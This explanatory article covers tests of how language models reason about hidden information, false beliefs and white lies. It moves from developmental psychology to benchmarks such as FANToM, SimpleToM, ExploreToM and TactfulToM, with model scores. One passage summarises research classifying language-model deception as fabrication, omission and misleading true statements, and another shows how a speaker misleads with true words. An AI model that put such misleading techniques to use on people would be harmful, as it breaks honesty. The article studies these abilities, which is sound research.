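# Tests of how language models reason under hidden information and social deception

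## What hidden information and deception demand of a reasoner

Tests of reasoning under hidden information and social deception put a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, into situations where different people know different things. Some are stories with questions about what the characters believe. Others are games, such as Hanabi, a card game in which each player sees everyone's cards except their own, and Werewolf, in which a few players secretly belong to the enemy side and lie about it. To do well in any of these tests, the model has to work out what someone else would conclude from the facts, as well as know the facts itself. Often it also has to work out how that person would interpret a sentence.

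Most of the concepts come from developmental psychology, philosophy and logic, and many are decades older than language models.

### Who knows what

Suppose ten-year-old Nora unwraps a birthday present from her aunt, a brown wool scarf that Nora thinks is hideous. "It's lovely," she says. Her brother Sam misses this because he is in the kitchen. But Sam went shopping with the aunt and read a notice at the till, which the aunt overlooked, saying that the shop exchanges anything until Saturday.

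Private information is a fact that one participant knows and others do not, such as Nora's opinion of the scarf or the exchange rule, which only Sam knows. A fact is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Nora and her aunt have common knowledge that the aunt gave Nora the scarf. Suppose the aunt left a sale sticker on it and Nora quietly peeled it off. Both know that the scarf was cheap, but the aunt does not know that Nora knows. The price is therefore not common knowledge, and the aunt can still hint that she spent a good deal.

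A first-order belief is a belief about the world, such as Nora's belief that the scarf cannot go back to the shop. A second-order belief is about another person's belief, such as Sam's belief that Nora thinks the scarf cannot go back. Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, knowledge and motives to others and to use them to predict or explain what they do. Top, Verbrugge and de Weerd (2026), in *A Dynamic Epistemic Logic with Lying and Theory of Mind Limitations*, define its order as the number of times a person can switch mental perspective. A zero-order reasoner considers only facts and visible behaviour. If Amy knows that Ben knows that she knows about a surprise party, she is reasoning at second order. People can manage only a few orders, and Top and colleagues connect this limit with working memory and processing speed. In one logic-puzzle study they review, most participants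 reasoned at first order.

The classic test of theory of mind is the false-belief task, which Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced in 1983. As Keller and Eisenmann (2026) describe it in *Understanding Large Language Models*, a child watches a character put an object in one place and leave. Someone then moves the object, and the experimenter asks where the character will look for it. In the best-known version, Sally puts a marble in a basket and Anne moves it to a box. A child who answers from their own knowledge says "box". To answer "basket" for the right reason, the child must keep Sally's outdated belief apart from the truth.

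In the second-order version, Sally peeks back through the door and sees the move, but Anne does not notice her. The question is where Anne thinks Sally will look. The right answer is again the basket, although Sally would now look in the box.

Children learn to pass the first-order task over a fairly short period. *A Longitudinal Study of the Relations Between Theory of Mind, Executive Function* (Zhao, Shang and colleagues, 2021) followed 97 Chinese preschoolers, of whom 10% passed at an average age of 46 months, 30% at 51 months and 51% at 54 months. Many question sets that researchers now give to language models descend from this task. These belief-tracking tests consist of questions about what characters know or believe, and the model never has to act on its answers.

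### Lies and other ways to mislead

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives a traditional definition of lying with four conditions: the speaker makes a statement, believes it to be false, addresses it to another person, and intends that person to believe it. The definition concerns only the speaker's mind, so a statement can be a lie even if it is true or the hearer rejects it. In a story by Jean-Paul Sartre, a prisoner tells his guards that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He thinks this is false, but the comrade turns out to be there. The prisoner lied, although he deceived nobody about the hiding place.

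Silence is not a lie on this definition, because a silent person makes no statement. If Nora puts the scarf in a drawer and never mentions it, she may mislead her aunt by omission. True statements can also mislead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Mary, whose boyfriend asks whether she has seen her former boyfriend this week. She truthfully answers that her former boyfriend has been ill for two weeks, but she went out with him the night before. Some writers count omissions or misleading truths as lies. Those who count any deliberate withholding as a lie treat lying and intentional deception as the same thing.

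Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hallucination to Scheming*, apply a similar division to language models: fabrication, omission and "pragmatic distortion", their name for true statements that mislead. Of the 50 existing benchmarks they coded, all test fabrication, nine test omission, and only three touch on misleading truths. They define deception without reference to intention, as any output that systematically creates or maintains false beliefs. This avoids the question of whether a program can intend anything, but it also makes an invented citation a form of deception even when it served no goal of the model's.

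A white lie is a false statement meant to spare someone's feelings or keep the peace. It is a real lie, because the speaker wants the hearer to believe it. By contrast, a servant who tells a visitor that "Madam is not at home" deceives no one if both understand this to mean that she is not receiving guests. *White Lies* (Erat and Gneezy, 2012) divides white lies by who gains. An altruistic white lie helps the hearer but leaves the speaker worse off, while a Pareto white lie helps both. When Nora says "It's lovely" about an itchy scarf, her lie is altruistic if it mainly means she has to wear the scarf all winter, and Pareto if it also saves her from an awkward afternoon. The paper's everyday example, repeated in *Does telling white lies signal pro-social preferences?* (2015), is a supervisor deciding whether to give a weak employee honest feedback that may damage the employee's confidence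 and later work.

In Erat and Gneezy's experiments, a large fraction of participants were reluctant to tell even a Pareto white lie, which would have benefited everyone. Others willingly told an altruistic white lie that cost them a little and helped someone else a lot. A language model that answers bluntly in a test may, like the first group, understand the social situation but have a strong tendency against saying false things.

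To lie successfully, Nora has to notice that her aunt cannot see her opinion, choose a statement her aunt will find believable, and predict what her aunt will believe after hearing it. She must also keep later answers consistent with the first one. Keller and Eisenmann, following Wimmer and Perner, explain that a deceiver aims to give the hearer a false belief as a step toward a further goal, and so must understand that other people can have false beliefs.

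How far ahead a liar must think depends on how suspicious the hearer is. Top and colleagues cite evidence that people assume others are telling the truth unless something makes them suspicious. A first-order model is enough to deceive a trusting hearer. A suspicious hearer thinks about the speaker's motives, and the speaker has to allow for that. In an old joke retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Pavel tells a fellow traveller that he is going to Pinsk. The other man calls him a liar for saying Pinsk to make him think of Minsk, when Pavel really is going to Pinsk. Players of Werewolf start out as suspicious as this man because they know from the rules that somebody at the table is lying.

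Evidence from small children complicates the claim that lying needs a grasp of false belief. Zhao and colleagues had children hide a sticker under one of two cups and then tell an experimenter where it was. At the first visit, the children pointed to the wrong cup on an average of 4.6 of 10 trials, though only one child in ten passed the false-belief task. Children's understanding that other people want different things predicted later growth in lying, but their false-belief scores did not. However, the experimenter always looked under the cup the child indicated, so a child could win every sticker by learning to point at the empty cup, without thinking about the experimenter's beliefs. A program that wins by deceiving opponents who believe everything may likewise not be reasoning about their beliefs.

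### Four things a test can measure

The gift scene allows at least four tests. The simplest is to ask what each person believes, such as whether the aunt thinks Nora likes the scarf, or whether Sam knows what Nora said.

A test can also ask why a character lied. *Investigating the Genetic Basis of Theory of Mind (ToM)* describes a story in which a character finds his aunt's new hat very ugly but tells her it is very nice. The examiner asks whether what he said was true and then why he said it. A reader can easily get the first question right and the second wrong, because the first only requires comparing his words with his opinion, while the second requires working out his motive.

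Choosing what to say is different again, because nobody has pointed out that there is a lie to consider. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested this with nine- and ten-year-olds in *Advanced theory of mind and children's prosocial lie-telling in middle childhood*. One assistant had each child rank possible presents, from comic books and snacks to a garbage bag and a crumpled piece of paper. A second assistant later gave the child one of the bad presents in a box, said "This is the gift I personally selected for you", and left while the child opened it. She then came back and asked how the child liked it, what was good about it and what the child planned to do with it. When the first assistant returned and asked the child's opinion again, every child wanted to swap. Children got one point if they had praised the gift to the giver, and a second if they had backed up the lie with plausible answers.

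The fourth kind of test requires a reasoner to act with a partner who has different information. Sam has no reason to mention the exchange rule because he hasn't heard that Nora dislikes the scarf, and she has no reason to complain to him because she thinks nothing can be done. One of them has to guess what the other is missing and say it, preferably in words that mean nothing to the aunt across the table. They succeed if the scarf goes back by Saturday, and they fail if neither child speaks up, even if they understand everyone's beliefs perfectly.

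These abilities are only loosely related in people. Lee and Imuta (2021), in *Lying and Theory of Mind*, pooled 81 studies of 7,826 children and found a correlation of 0.23 between theory of mind and lying, so each accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. To look for a causal link, Gao and colleagues took 66 children who had told the truth about the bad present and gave about half of them four weekly lessons on stories about misunderstanding, persuasion, bluff and jokes. They left out white lies to avoid teaching the answer. Two weeks later, the trained children scored 6.47 out of 8 for explaining such stories and 0.81 out of 2 for the white lie, compared with 3.52 and 0.21 in the control group. Both differences had disappeared six months later. Practice in explaining minds therefore changed what children said for a time, but the gain in story scores accounted for only 6.4% of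 the variation in lying. The trained group also did writing exercises that the control group skipped, which may have helped too.

### Choosing words by their effect

The rational speech act model, whose basic version Michael Frank and Noah Goodman published in 2012, is a mathematical account from psychology of how speakers choose words and how listeners interpret them. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (Scontras, Tessler and Franke, 2021) describes it as three layers of reasoning. At the bottom is an imaginary literal listener, who takes every utterance at face value. In the middle, a speaker chooses words by predicting how this listener will react. At the top, a pragmatic listener infers from the words what such a speaker must have meant.

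Here w is a state of the world, u is an utterance, and P(w) is how likely w seemed before anyone spoke. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to".

Literal(w | u) ∝ P(w) if u is true in w, and 0 otherwise

Speaker(u | w) ∝ exp(α × U(u, w)), where U(u, w) = log Literal(w | u) − cost(u)

Listener(w | u) ∝ Speaker(u | w) × P(w)

The last line is Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating beliefs on evidence. It multiplies how likely each state was beforehand by how likely that state made the evidence, then rescales the results so that the probabilities add up to one. In the middle line, U is the usefulness of an utterance, which is high when the literal listener would end up confident of the true state and the words take little effort. The number α controls how strictly the speaker favors the most useful words. The course notes *Rational Speech Act models* explain that a speaker with α at zero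 picks words at random, and that as α grows the speaker settles on the single best option.

*Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference* (Goodman and Frank, 2016) illustrates the model with a game about faces. A version with two faces works just as well. One face has only glasses, and the other has glasses and a hat. One of them is the speaker's friend, and the speaker may say either "my friend has glasses" or "my friend has a hat". At the start, each face is equally likely to be the friend. The model penalizes neither sentence, and α is 1.

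| | Glasses only | Hat and glasses |
|---|---|---|
| Literal listener, on hearing "glasses" | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Literal listener, on hearing "hat" | 0 | 1 |
| Chance that the speaker says "glasses" | 1 | 1/3 |
| Chance that the speaker says "hat" | 0 | 2/3 |
| Pragmatic listener, on hearing "glasses" | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| Pragmatic listener, on hearing "hat" | 0 | 1 |

"Glasses" is true of both faces, so it leaves the literal listener with even odds. A speaker whose friend has both items finds "hat" twice as useful, because it leads the literal listener to the right face with probability 1 instead of 1/2, so the speaker says "hat" two times in three. A speaker whose friend has only glasses must say "glasses". The pragmatic listener compares the two chances of hearing "glasses", 1 and 1/3, and assigns probability 3/4 to the face without a hat, since a speaker whose friend had a hat would probably have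 said so. Earlier expectations can cancel this inference. If the pragmatic listener already thought the face with the hat three times as likely, hearing "glasses" would bring the odds back to even. Without that expectation, raising α to 4 increases the probability from 3/4 to 17/18.

The same table shows how a speaker can mislead. Suppose the friend has both items and the speaker wants to conceal the hat. "My friend has glasses" is true, but a listener who expects a helpful speaker will assign a probability of 3/4 to the wrong face. Mary misleads her boyfriend in the same way. A lie works even better here. If the friend has only glasses and the speaker says "hat", the listener becomes certain of the wrong face. Both tricks depend on the listener assuming that the speaker is helpful, so a listener who suspects a trick needs a different model of the speaker. Researchers can supply one by changing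 U, for instance by adding kindness to it, which produces a polite speaker.

The basic model predicts people's behavior well in simple games. In one experiment that Goodman and Frank review, participants divided 100 dollars among possible answers, and their average bets closely matched the model's predictions. In several experiments that required more layers of "I think that you think", participants did no better than chance, although a later study found signs of deeper reasoning in about 15% of people.

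### Partners and ratings

When a test involves several players, the score depends on who the others are. In self-play, the whole team consists of copies of one model, while in cross-play it mixes different models or people. Copies have an advantage because each one tends to interpret a hint the way it would have meant it. Two copies could use "glasses" to mean the face with the hat and never make a mistake, but any outsider would misunderstand. A model can therefore score well in self-play and still work poorly with strangers, which only cross-play can reveal.

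For competitive games, researchers often report an Elo rating, a score from chess based on wins and losses. A player rated D points above an opponent should score 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)) per game on average, which is 0.5 for equal players and about 0.76 for a lead of 200 points. After each game the winner takes points from the loser, and more if the win was unexpected. Adding 500 points to every player's rating would not change the predictions, so a rating has meaning only within the group that produced it. A model rated 1,600 after playing weak opponents may therefore be worse at deception than one rated 1,400 among strong opponents.

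## Belief-tracking tests: FANToM and SimpleToM

Most research on theory of mind in language models has used belief-tracking tests. *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) covers 58 papers and finds that most of the work relied on false-belief tasks, usually the Sally-Anne story or the Smarties task, in which a container holds something other than what its packaging suggests.

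### The dispute between Kosinski and Ullman

In 2023 two psychologists drew opposite conclusions from such stories. In *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*, Kosinski (2023) gave 40 of them to a series of models. The first version of OpenAI's GPT-3, from May 2020, solved about 40%, comparable to a child of three and a half. A version from January 2022 solved 70%, comparable to a six-year-old. Kosinski suggested that theory of mind might have emerged on its own as the models' language skills improved.

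*Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) tests GPT-3.5 on stories about what people believe. In one story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and cannot see inside. GPT-3.5 correctly answered that she would believe the label, with 99% probability. Ullman then changed the story so that Sam had no reason to believe the label. GPT-3.5 still gave "chocolate" a probability of 95% when the bag was transparent, 98% when Sam could not read, 97% when a friend she trusted had told her about the popcorn, and 87% when she had filled the bag and written the label herself. In another story, Mark moves a cat from a basket to a box while John is out. Asked where Mark thinks the cat is, GPT-3.5 answered "basket" with 99% probability, although Mark had just moved it.

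Ullman argued that such failures should count for more than a good average. If a machine gets 100 small multiplications right and then fails completely at 213 × 261, it has probably memorized answers. He also rejected Kosinski's claim that researchers must either credit a passing model with theory of mind or stop trusting the same tests for people. He replied that when people judge another mind, they also consider how it probably reaches its answers. A story test can therefore be good evidence about a child but weak evidence about a program whose training data may have included the same story many times.

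Kosinski's later version, *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024), made the test much harder to pass by relying on familiar patterns. Each task added three control stories in which the character's belief is true, and reversed versions of all four stories. A model solved a task only if it got all eight stories right. Under this rule, a GPT-3 version from November 2022 solved only 20% of the tasks, although its predecessor had solved 70% under the earlier rule. GPT-4, from June 2023, solved 75%, again performing like a six-year-old.

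*Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen, 2024) examined why models struggled with the altered stories by changing the transparent-bag story one step at a time. Models often failed to infer that someone who sees a transparent container recognizes what is in it. Keller and Eisenmann report that stating this explicitly removed many of the errors. At least some of the failures on Ullman's stories therefore came more from missing common sense about transparent containers than from trouble tracking beliefs.

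Other evidence suggested that the models' success did not depend entirely on remembered wording. In a study first published in 2023 and reprinted in Van Dijk (2025), *Theory of mind in language, minds, and machines*, 11 models and 73 children aged seven to ten took several classic tests. The models were also given versions with new names and objects, and entirely new stories with the same underlying problem. GPT models trained to follow instructions beat the other models and often the children, while models without such training mostly failed. However, even GPT-4 did not always do as well on rewritten second-order stories as on the originals.

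### FANToM: six questions about one fact

*FANToM* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2023) uses several questions about the same fact to distinguish understanding from a habit that happens to produce right answers. The team wrote about 10,000 questions on 256 conversations. An OpenAI model wrote the conversations, which are small talk on subjects such as pets and retirement, with characters leaving and rejoining. Human checkers reviewed the conversations and answers, and the team dropped the roughly 8.6% of question sets that the checkers marked as wrong.

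In one conversation, Kailey leaves to get a coffee. While she is away, Linda tells David and Sally that her dog is a golden retriever. Kailey comes back and the conversation continues. The model reads the whole conversation, including what Kailey missed, and answers six types of question.

| Type | Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Belief, in the model's own words | What breed would Kailey think Linda's dog is? | She does not know |
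| Belief, two options | The same | She does not know (the other option is a golden retriever) |
| Answerability, list | Who knows the correct answer to the question about the breed? | Linda, David, Sally |
| Answerability, yes or no | Does David know the correct answer? | Yes |
| Access, list | The dog is a golden retriever. Who knows this? | Linda, David, Sally |
| Access, yes or no | Does Sally know this? | Yes |

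The yes-or-no questions are repeated for each character. All six question types require working out who was present when Linda spoke. The wrong answers to the belief questions deliberately share more words with the conversation than the right ones, so a model that only matches words will choose them.

On the strictest scores, a model earns credit only if it answers every question about a fact correctly. Suppose a model gets each of five question types right 80% of the time. If its mistakes are independent, it will get all five right only about 33% of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). But if it has worked out who was in the room, it should get all five right or all five wrong, and the combined score should stay near 80%. A large drop therefore suggests that the model reached some of its right answers by other means. Kim and colleagues call this "illusory" theory of mind.

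GPT-4 did much worse when it had to answer every question in a set correctly. In June 2023 it scored 85.9 on the yes-or-no answerability questions and 90.3 on the yes-or-no access questions, on a 100-point scale that balances false alarms against misses. When told to think step by step, it answered all the answerability questions about a fact correctly in 40.2% of sets and all the access questions in 57.7%. It got both types and the two-option belief question right in only 26.6% of sets. If the two types tested unrelated skills, it would get both right in about 23% of sets, and if they tested the same skill, in about 40%. The actual figure is closer to 23%, although the belief question also lowered it.

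Other models scored far lower with the same instruction, with ChatGPT at 3.7% and Meta's Llama 2 at 0.4%. Flan-T5 XL, a small Google model, reached 53.7% after further training on FANToM itself. The trained model matched people on single question types, but its answers were still not fully consistent across them.

People scored 87.5%, but the comparison favors them because they had fewer chances to contradict themselves. Eleven computer science students answered 32 sets between them, and Kim and colleagues did not ask them the yes-or-no questions, which seemed redundant after the lists. A few answers in the key are also debatable. In one conversation, Gina misses Anna's explanation that she got through hard workouts by remembering why she wanted to get fit. Gina later hears Anna say that she likes upbeat songs. According to the key, Gina believes that the songs motivated Anna, but a careful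 reader might say that Gina doesn't know what did.

The test date matters, even within a year. GPT-4's score fell from 26.6% to 14.8% when the team repeated the test in October 2023 under the same version name.

### SimpleToM: from knowing to applying

FANToM's questions are all about who knows what. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, wanted to find out whether models use that knowledge when nobody mentions it. In one of their two-sentence stories, a can of Pringles contains moldy chips, and Mary picks it up in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. Three questions follow:

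- Is Mary likely to be aware of the mold?
- Will she pay for the chips or report the mold?
- Mary paid for the chips. Was that reasonable?

She can't know about the mold, so she will pay, and paying is reasonable. The stories avoid words such as "sees" and "notices", which would hint that someone's knowledge matters. Language models wrote 3,600 stories about everyday situations such as second-hand sales, locked phones and opaque bags. SimpleToM includes the 1,147 in which three human annotators found no fault.

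Every question has two possible answers, so guessing would score about 50%. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for some of the 21 models. The last four are reasoning models, meaning their developers trained them to write out a long chain of thought before answering.

| Model | Knowledge | Next action | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (November 2023) | 36.5 | 7.6 | 29.1 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
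| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 97.8 | 58.2 | 10.0 |
| GPT-4.5 preview (February 2025) | 97.0 | 67.8 | 26.7 |
| o1-preview (September 2024) | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |
| o1 (December 2024) | 98.6 | 58.8 | 32.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |

GPT-5 scored 34 points lower on the question about the next action than on the one about knowledge, and another 24 points lower on the one about judgment. Newer models were not reliably better, since o1-preview beat both o1 and GPT-5 on the action and judgment questions. Llama's 10% on judgment is far below chance, so it was repeatedly making the same mistake. It treated Mary as unreasonable for buying chips that the reader knows are moldy.

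A model might take "reasonable" to mean "a good idea, given the mold", but when Gu and colleagues tried several other wordings with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, none of them scored above 30%. The word is also an unlikely cause of the errors in predicting the next action. In another story, Emily carries a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside, and a neighbor sees her. GPT-4o predicted that the neighbor would keep away and call animal control. When told to think step by step, it wrote that safety would be the neighbor's main concern and gave the same wrong answer.

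Scores improved a great deal when the researchers put a reminder, consisting of the knowledge question and the model's own answer, before the other two questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 67.0% to 96.9% on the next action and from 24.9% to 84.1% on the judgment, while GPT-4o rose to 82.8% and 42.2%. A general instruction to think step by step helped much less, but combining the reminder with an instruction to consider what each person is aware of raised three models' averages to between 94% and 97%. The models could do the reasoning but often did not start it unprompted. In the scarf example, such a model would correctly say that the aunt does not know Nora's opinion, but might still mention it in front of her.

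The high scores for knowledge may also be misleading, because the main character never knows the hidden fact and the correct answer to the first question is therefore always no. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, scored 91.8% on this question, while the larger Llama 3.2 3B scored 62.1%. A fixed preference for one answer could explain that result. Gu and colleagues left out stories with true beliefs because a model can answer those from the facts alone, but such stories, which Kosinski used as controls, can detect a model that always assumes ignorance.

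### ExploreToM: a search for hard stories

Models find a fixed set of test stories easier once those stories, or similar ones, enter their training data. *Explore Theory-of-Mind* (Sclar, Yu and colleagues, 2024) therefore introduces a program, ExploreToM, that builds new stories around a particular model's mistakes. The program combines actions such as entering a room, moving an object, salting an apple, or telling someone something in private. For each action, the researchers programmed how the world changes and who learns of it. For example, if Beth salts the apple while Diane secretly watches, Diane knows the apple is salted, but Beth doesn't know that Diane knows. The program tracks what happens and who knows about it, then computes the correct answers. People agreed with 99 of the 100 answers they checked.

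To find hard stories, the program uses A*, a standard search method that extends the most promising candidate first. It gives each unfinished story s a cost, and lower is better:

f(s) = g(s) + h(s)

h(s) = α × (1 − share of sampled continuations that meet the user's conditions)

Here g(s) is the share of questions about the story that the model answers correctly. The conditions might require the finished story to have three people and four important actions. The researchers set α to 0.1 and sampled 50 continuations. If the model answers 40% of the questions correctly and 20 of the 50 continuations fail the conditions, the cost is 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.44. A story that the model answers 60% correctly costs at least 0.6, so the program extends the first one. Because α is small, the cost depends mostly on difficulty. When the story is finished, a language model can turn the list of actions into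 natural prose.

The paper's headline result, from December 2024, is that accuracy fell as low as 9% for GPT-4o and 0% for Llama 3.1 70B. Those were the lowest scores across 18 combinations of actions. GPT-4o scored up to 77% on other combinations, and 61% on a random sample of questions from the stories built against it. The program chose all these stories because the model failed on them, so the scores aren't comparable to ordinary test scores. Generating many stories at random and keeping the hardest produced a set only two points easier than the program's search did, with the same number of model calls.

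For about half of the questions, every character would give the same answer, so a model only needs to follow what happened. GPT-4o got 37% of these right, compared with 58% of the questions where the characters' beliefs differ. Many of its errors therefore came from losing track of objects and rooms.

Sclar and colleagues also used the stories to train a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on 79,700 questions with answers. Its score rose from 68% to 95% on ToMi, an older set of computer-generated Sally-Anne-style stories, and from 30% to 59% on Hi-ToM, which has deeper nesting of beliefs. On FANToM, its score went from 0.3% to 0.2%. The researchers attribute this to length, since FANToM's conversations can run to more than 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the training stories had at most 300. They may be right, but the training still helped only with material that resembled the training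 stories.

### Which of these tests are solved

SimpleToM's knowledge question has been close to solved since 2024, when several models passed 95%. ToMi is also largely solved, since a small model reached 95% after training on similar stories. In August 2025, GPT-5 was still far from solving SimpleToM's other two questions without reminders, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is more than a year older, averaged 97% with reminders. The FANToM scores above are from 2023 models, and the ExploreToM scores are from 2024 models. Developers have since released several generations of stronger models, and the old failures are not evidence of what the newer models can do.

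### What the questions measure

A high score on a theory-of-mind test doesn't show how the model reached its answers. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) argues that researchers disagree about whether language models have theory of mind partly because they define it differently. Some mean giving the same answers as people, and others mean reaching those answers by the same mental steps. The paper draws a comparison with the mirror test, in which an animal that sees a red dot on its reflection and touches its own forehead appears to recognize itself. A robot programmed to raise its arm whenever it detects a red dot would also pass, but this would prove neither that the robot recognizes itself nor that the test is useless for animals. Much of the favorable evidence on language models concerns matching answers, and much of the unfavorable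 evidence concerns the steps, so both can be correct.

A test can also overrate a model if a company trains the model on examples that researchers published to expose its faults, which Hu and colleagues call "training away". The score then rises while the method stays the same, as when a lookup table for multiplication gains a few entries. New stories do not fully solve this, because companies can keep updating a closed model with whatever people type into it. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend testing open models that nobody can change afterwards. The unexplained change in GPT-4's FANToM score between June and October 2023 supports that advice, even though the score fell rather than rose.

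Tests can also underrate a model. A harder story usually demands more memory, physical knowledge or attention, and a model may fail for lack of any of these. ExploreToM's results on questions where everyone agrees and the transparent bag are both clear examples. Hu and colleagues point to an experiment in which people also did worse on Ullman's altered stories, though still much better than the models.

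The wording of the stories is a further problem. In real life, a misleading label is one detail among many, but mentioning it in a story suggests that it matters. One test story says that a hard drive of audio files is "confusingly" labeled as video, yet the expected answer is that nobody is confused, because the boss has explained. SimpleToM may have a similar weakness, since half of each story is about a danger that the character cannot see. Wording does not fully account for the models' errors, however. In a small comparison on 50 of the stories, people's accuracy dropped much less than the models' did from one question to the next.

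A chatbot's answers may matter more to someone deploying it than how it reaches them, and Hu and colleagues accept that a product that could hurt people should face the hardest tests available. How models reach their answers has also become easier to study directly. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, examined the inner workings of two open models, mainly Qwen2.5-14B, as the models solved false-belief stories. They found a group of attention heads, components that carry information between words, that track whether a representation still matches the current state of the world. The same pattern appeared when the outdated representation was a photograph, and even in tasks without natural language. The models therefore seem to rely partly on a general ability to notice that a record is out of date. This ability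 goes beyond memorizing stories but is not specific to minds. The researchers leave open whether the models also have mechanisms used only for beliefs.

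## Understanding white lies: TactfulToM

*TactfulToM* (Liu, Pretty and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models understand why someone would deliberately tell a friend something false. FANToM and SimpleToM cover only what a character knows and will do next. TactfulToM has about 6,700 questions on 100 English conversations among four people. As in FANToM, people leave the conversation and come back, so each of them hears only part of it.

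TactfulToM started from a story in the Strange Stories, a test that the psychologist Francesca Happé published in 1994. Helen hopes for a rabbit, but her parents give her encyclopedias. "It's just what I wanted," she tells them. As with the story of the aunt's ugly hat, the questions are whether what Helen said was true and why she said it.

### The parts of a white lie

Liu and colleagues divide each white lie into three parts, which they call a triplet. In Helen's case, the truth is that she wanted a rabbit, the lie is that the books were just what she wanted, and the real reason is that she did not want to hurt her parents' feelings.

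The four people in each conversation have roles that depend on what they know. The liar and the accomplice know all three parts. The observer knows only the truth, and the target hears only the lie. In the scarf example, Nora is the liar and her aunt is the target. If Nora had told Sam that she hated the scarf but would hide her dislike for their aunt's sake, Sam would be her accomplice. A cousin who had only heard Nora call the scarf hideous would be an observer. In some conversations, the accomplice joins in the lie.

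The researchers collected examples of white lies from interviews, social media and other online sources, and turned them into 100 plots. GPT-4o then wrote the dialogue in four steps:

1. All four people chat.
2. The target and the observer leave, and the liar and the accomplice talk about the real reason.
3. The observer comes back, the truth comes up, and the observer leaves again.
4. The target comes back and hears the lie.

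In early trials GPT-4o had trouble recognizing white lies, so Liu and colleagues never asked it to write one. They gave it one part of the triplet at a time. They usually generated each of the later steps three or four times and kept the best version. Three people then checked whether every conversation was coherent and safe and whether its white lie was believable. Seven conversations had one objector each, and none had more.

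The conversations also differ in how much they reveal about the truth. Suppose someone turns down an invitation by claiming to have a reservation tonight. At level 1, the conversation has already established that they have no reservation. At level 2, it has only established that they haven't decided what to do tonight, so the claim is doubtful but not disproved. At level 3, nobody mentions the evening apart from this claim, so a reader has to suspect the lie from the real reason alone.

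Finally, there are five classes of lie:

- social evasion, such as making an excuse to avoid an invitation (36 conversations)
- preserving a child's imagination, as with Santa Claus (9)
- emotional soothing, such as a gentle story about a death (14)
- building someone's confidence (16)
- hiding a mistake (25)

The first and last are Pareto white lies, because the liar gains too. Liu and colleagues count the other three as altruistic.

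### One invitation, eight kinds of question

In one conversation, Pearl, Jamey, Marithza and Donyae plan an evening of cooking together. Donyae leaves to submit some papers and Pearl leaves to make a call. While they are away, Jamey tells Marithza that upscale places are expensive and not as nice as casual ones. Donyae comes back, offers to make enchiladas, and leaves again. Then Pearl returns, says "speaking of five-star", and suggests a new Italian restaurant. Jamey says, "I have to work this weekend."

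Jamey is the liar, Marithza the accomplice, Donyae the observer and Pearl the target. Nobody has mentioned Jamey's weekend before, so this appears to be a level 3 conversation. Liu and colleagues give the expected answer to the question about Jamey's motive. The other answers in the table follow from the paper's question templates and the four roles.

| Type | Question | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
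| Fact | Who discussed Jamey's dislike of expensive restaurants? | Jamey and Marithza |
| Belief | What does Jamey believe about Pearl's view of this dislike? | That Pearl is unaware of it |
| Information access | Who knows about the dislike? | Jamey and Marithza |
| Answerability | Who could answer the fact question correctly? | Jamey and Marithza |
| Comprehension | Was it true that Jamey had to work? | No |
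| Justification | Why did Jamey say it? | To decline politely, without making Pearl feel bad about choosing an expensive restaurant |
| Lie ability | What does Jamey believe that makes the lie possible? | That Pearl is unaware of the dislike |
| Lie detectability | Who knows whether Jamey's statement was true? | Jamey and Marithza |

The first four question types test whether a model can track who knows what, as FANToM does. The next two are Happé's original questions. Liu and colleagues added the last two to test whether a model can reason about what makes a lie possible and who could detect it. Most questions come in two formats, such as multiple choice and free answer, or a list of names and a series of yes-or-no questions.

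One of the wrong options for Jamey's motive is that Jamey really has to work. Nothing in the conversation rules this out, since Jamey could dislike expensive restaurants and also have to work. Marithza cannot be sure either, although the roles require her to know. The expected answers rely on the reader assuming that the remark about restaurants is there for a reason. Most readers probably would, but a model that believes Jamey's excuse does not contradict the text.

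### How the models scored

Liu and colleagues say they tested nine models but name eight. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on three types of question. The first two are multiple choice, and the third requires a complete list of names. "Step by step" means the prompt included an instruction to reason before answering.

| | Was it true? | Why say it? | Who could tell? |
|---|---|---|---|
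| People | 92 | 95 | 91 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 55 | 48 | 33 |
| GPT-4o, step by step | 71 | 54 | 7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025) | 54 | 61 | 24 |
| DeepSeek-V3, step by step | 58 | 75 | 27 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | 63 | 68 | 24 |
| o1 (December 2024) | 43 | 38 | 5 |
| o3-mini (January 2025) | 27 | 36 | 21 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (2024) | 40 | 56 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B (2024) | 33 | 55 | 8 |
| QwQ-32B (2025) | 21 | 44 | 12 |

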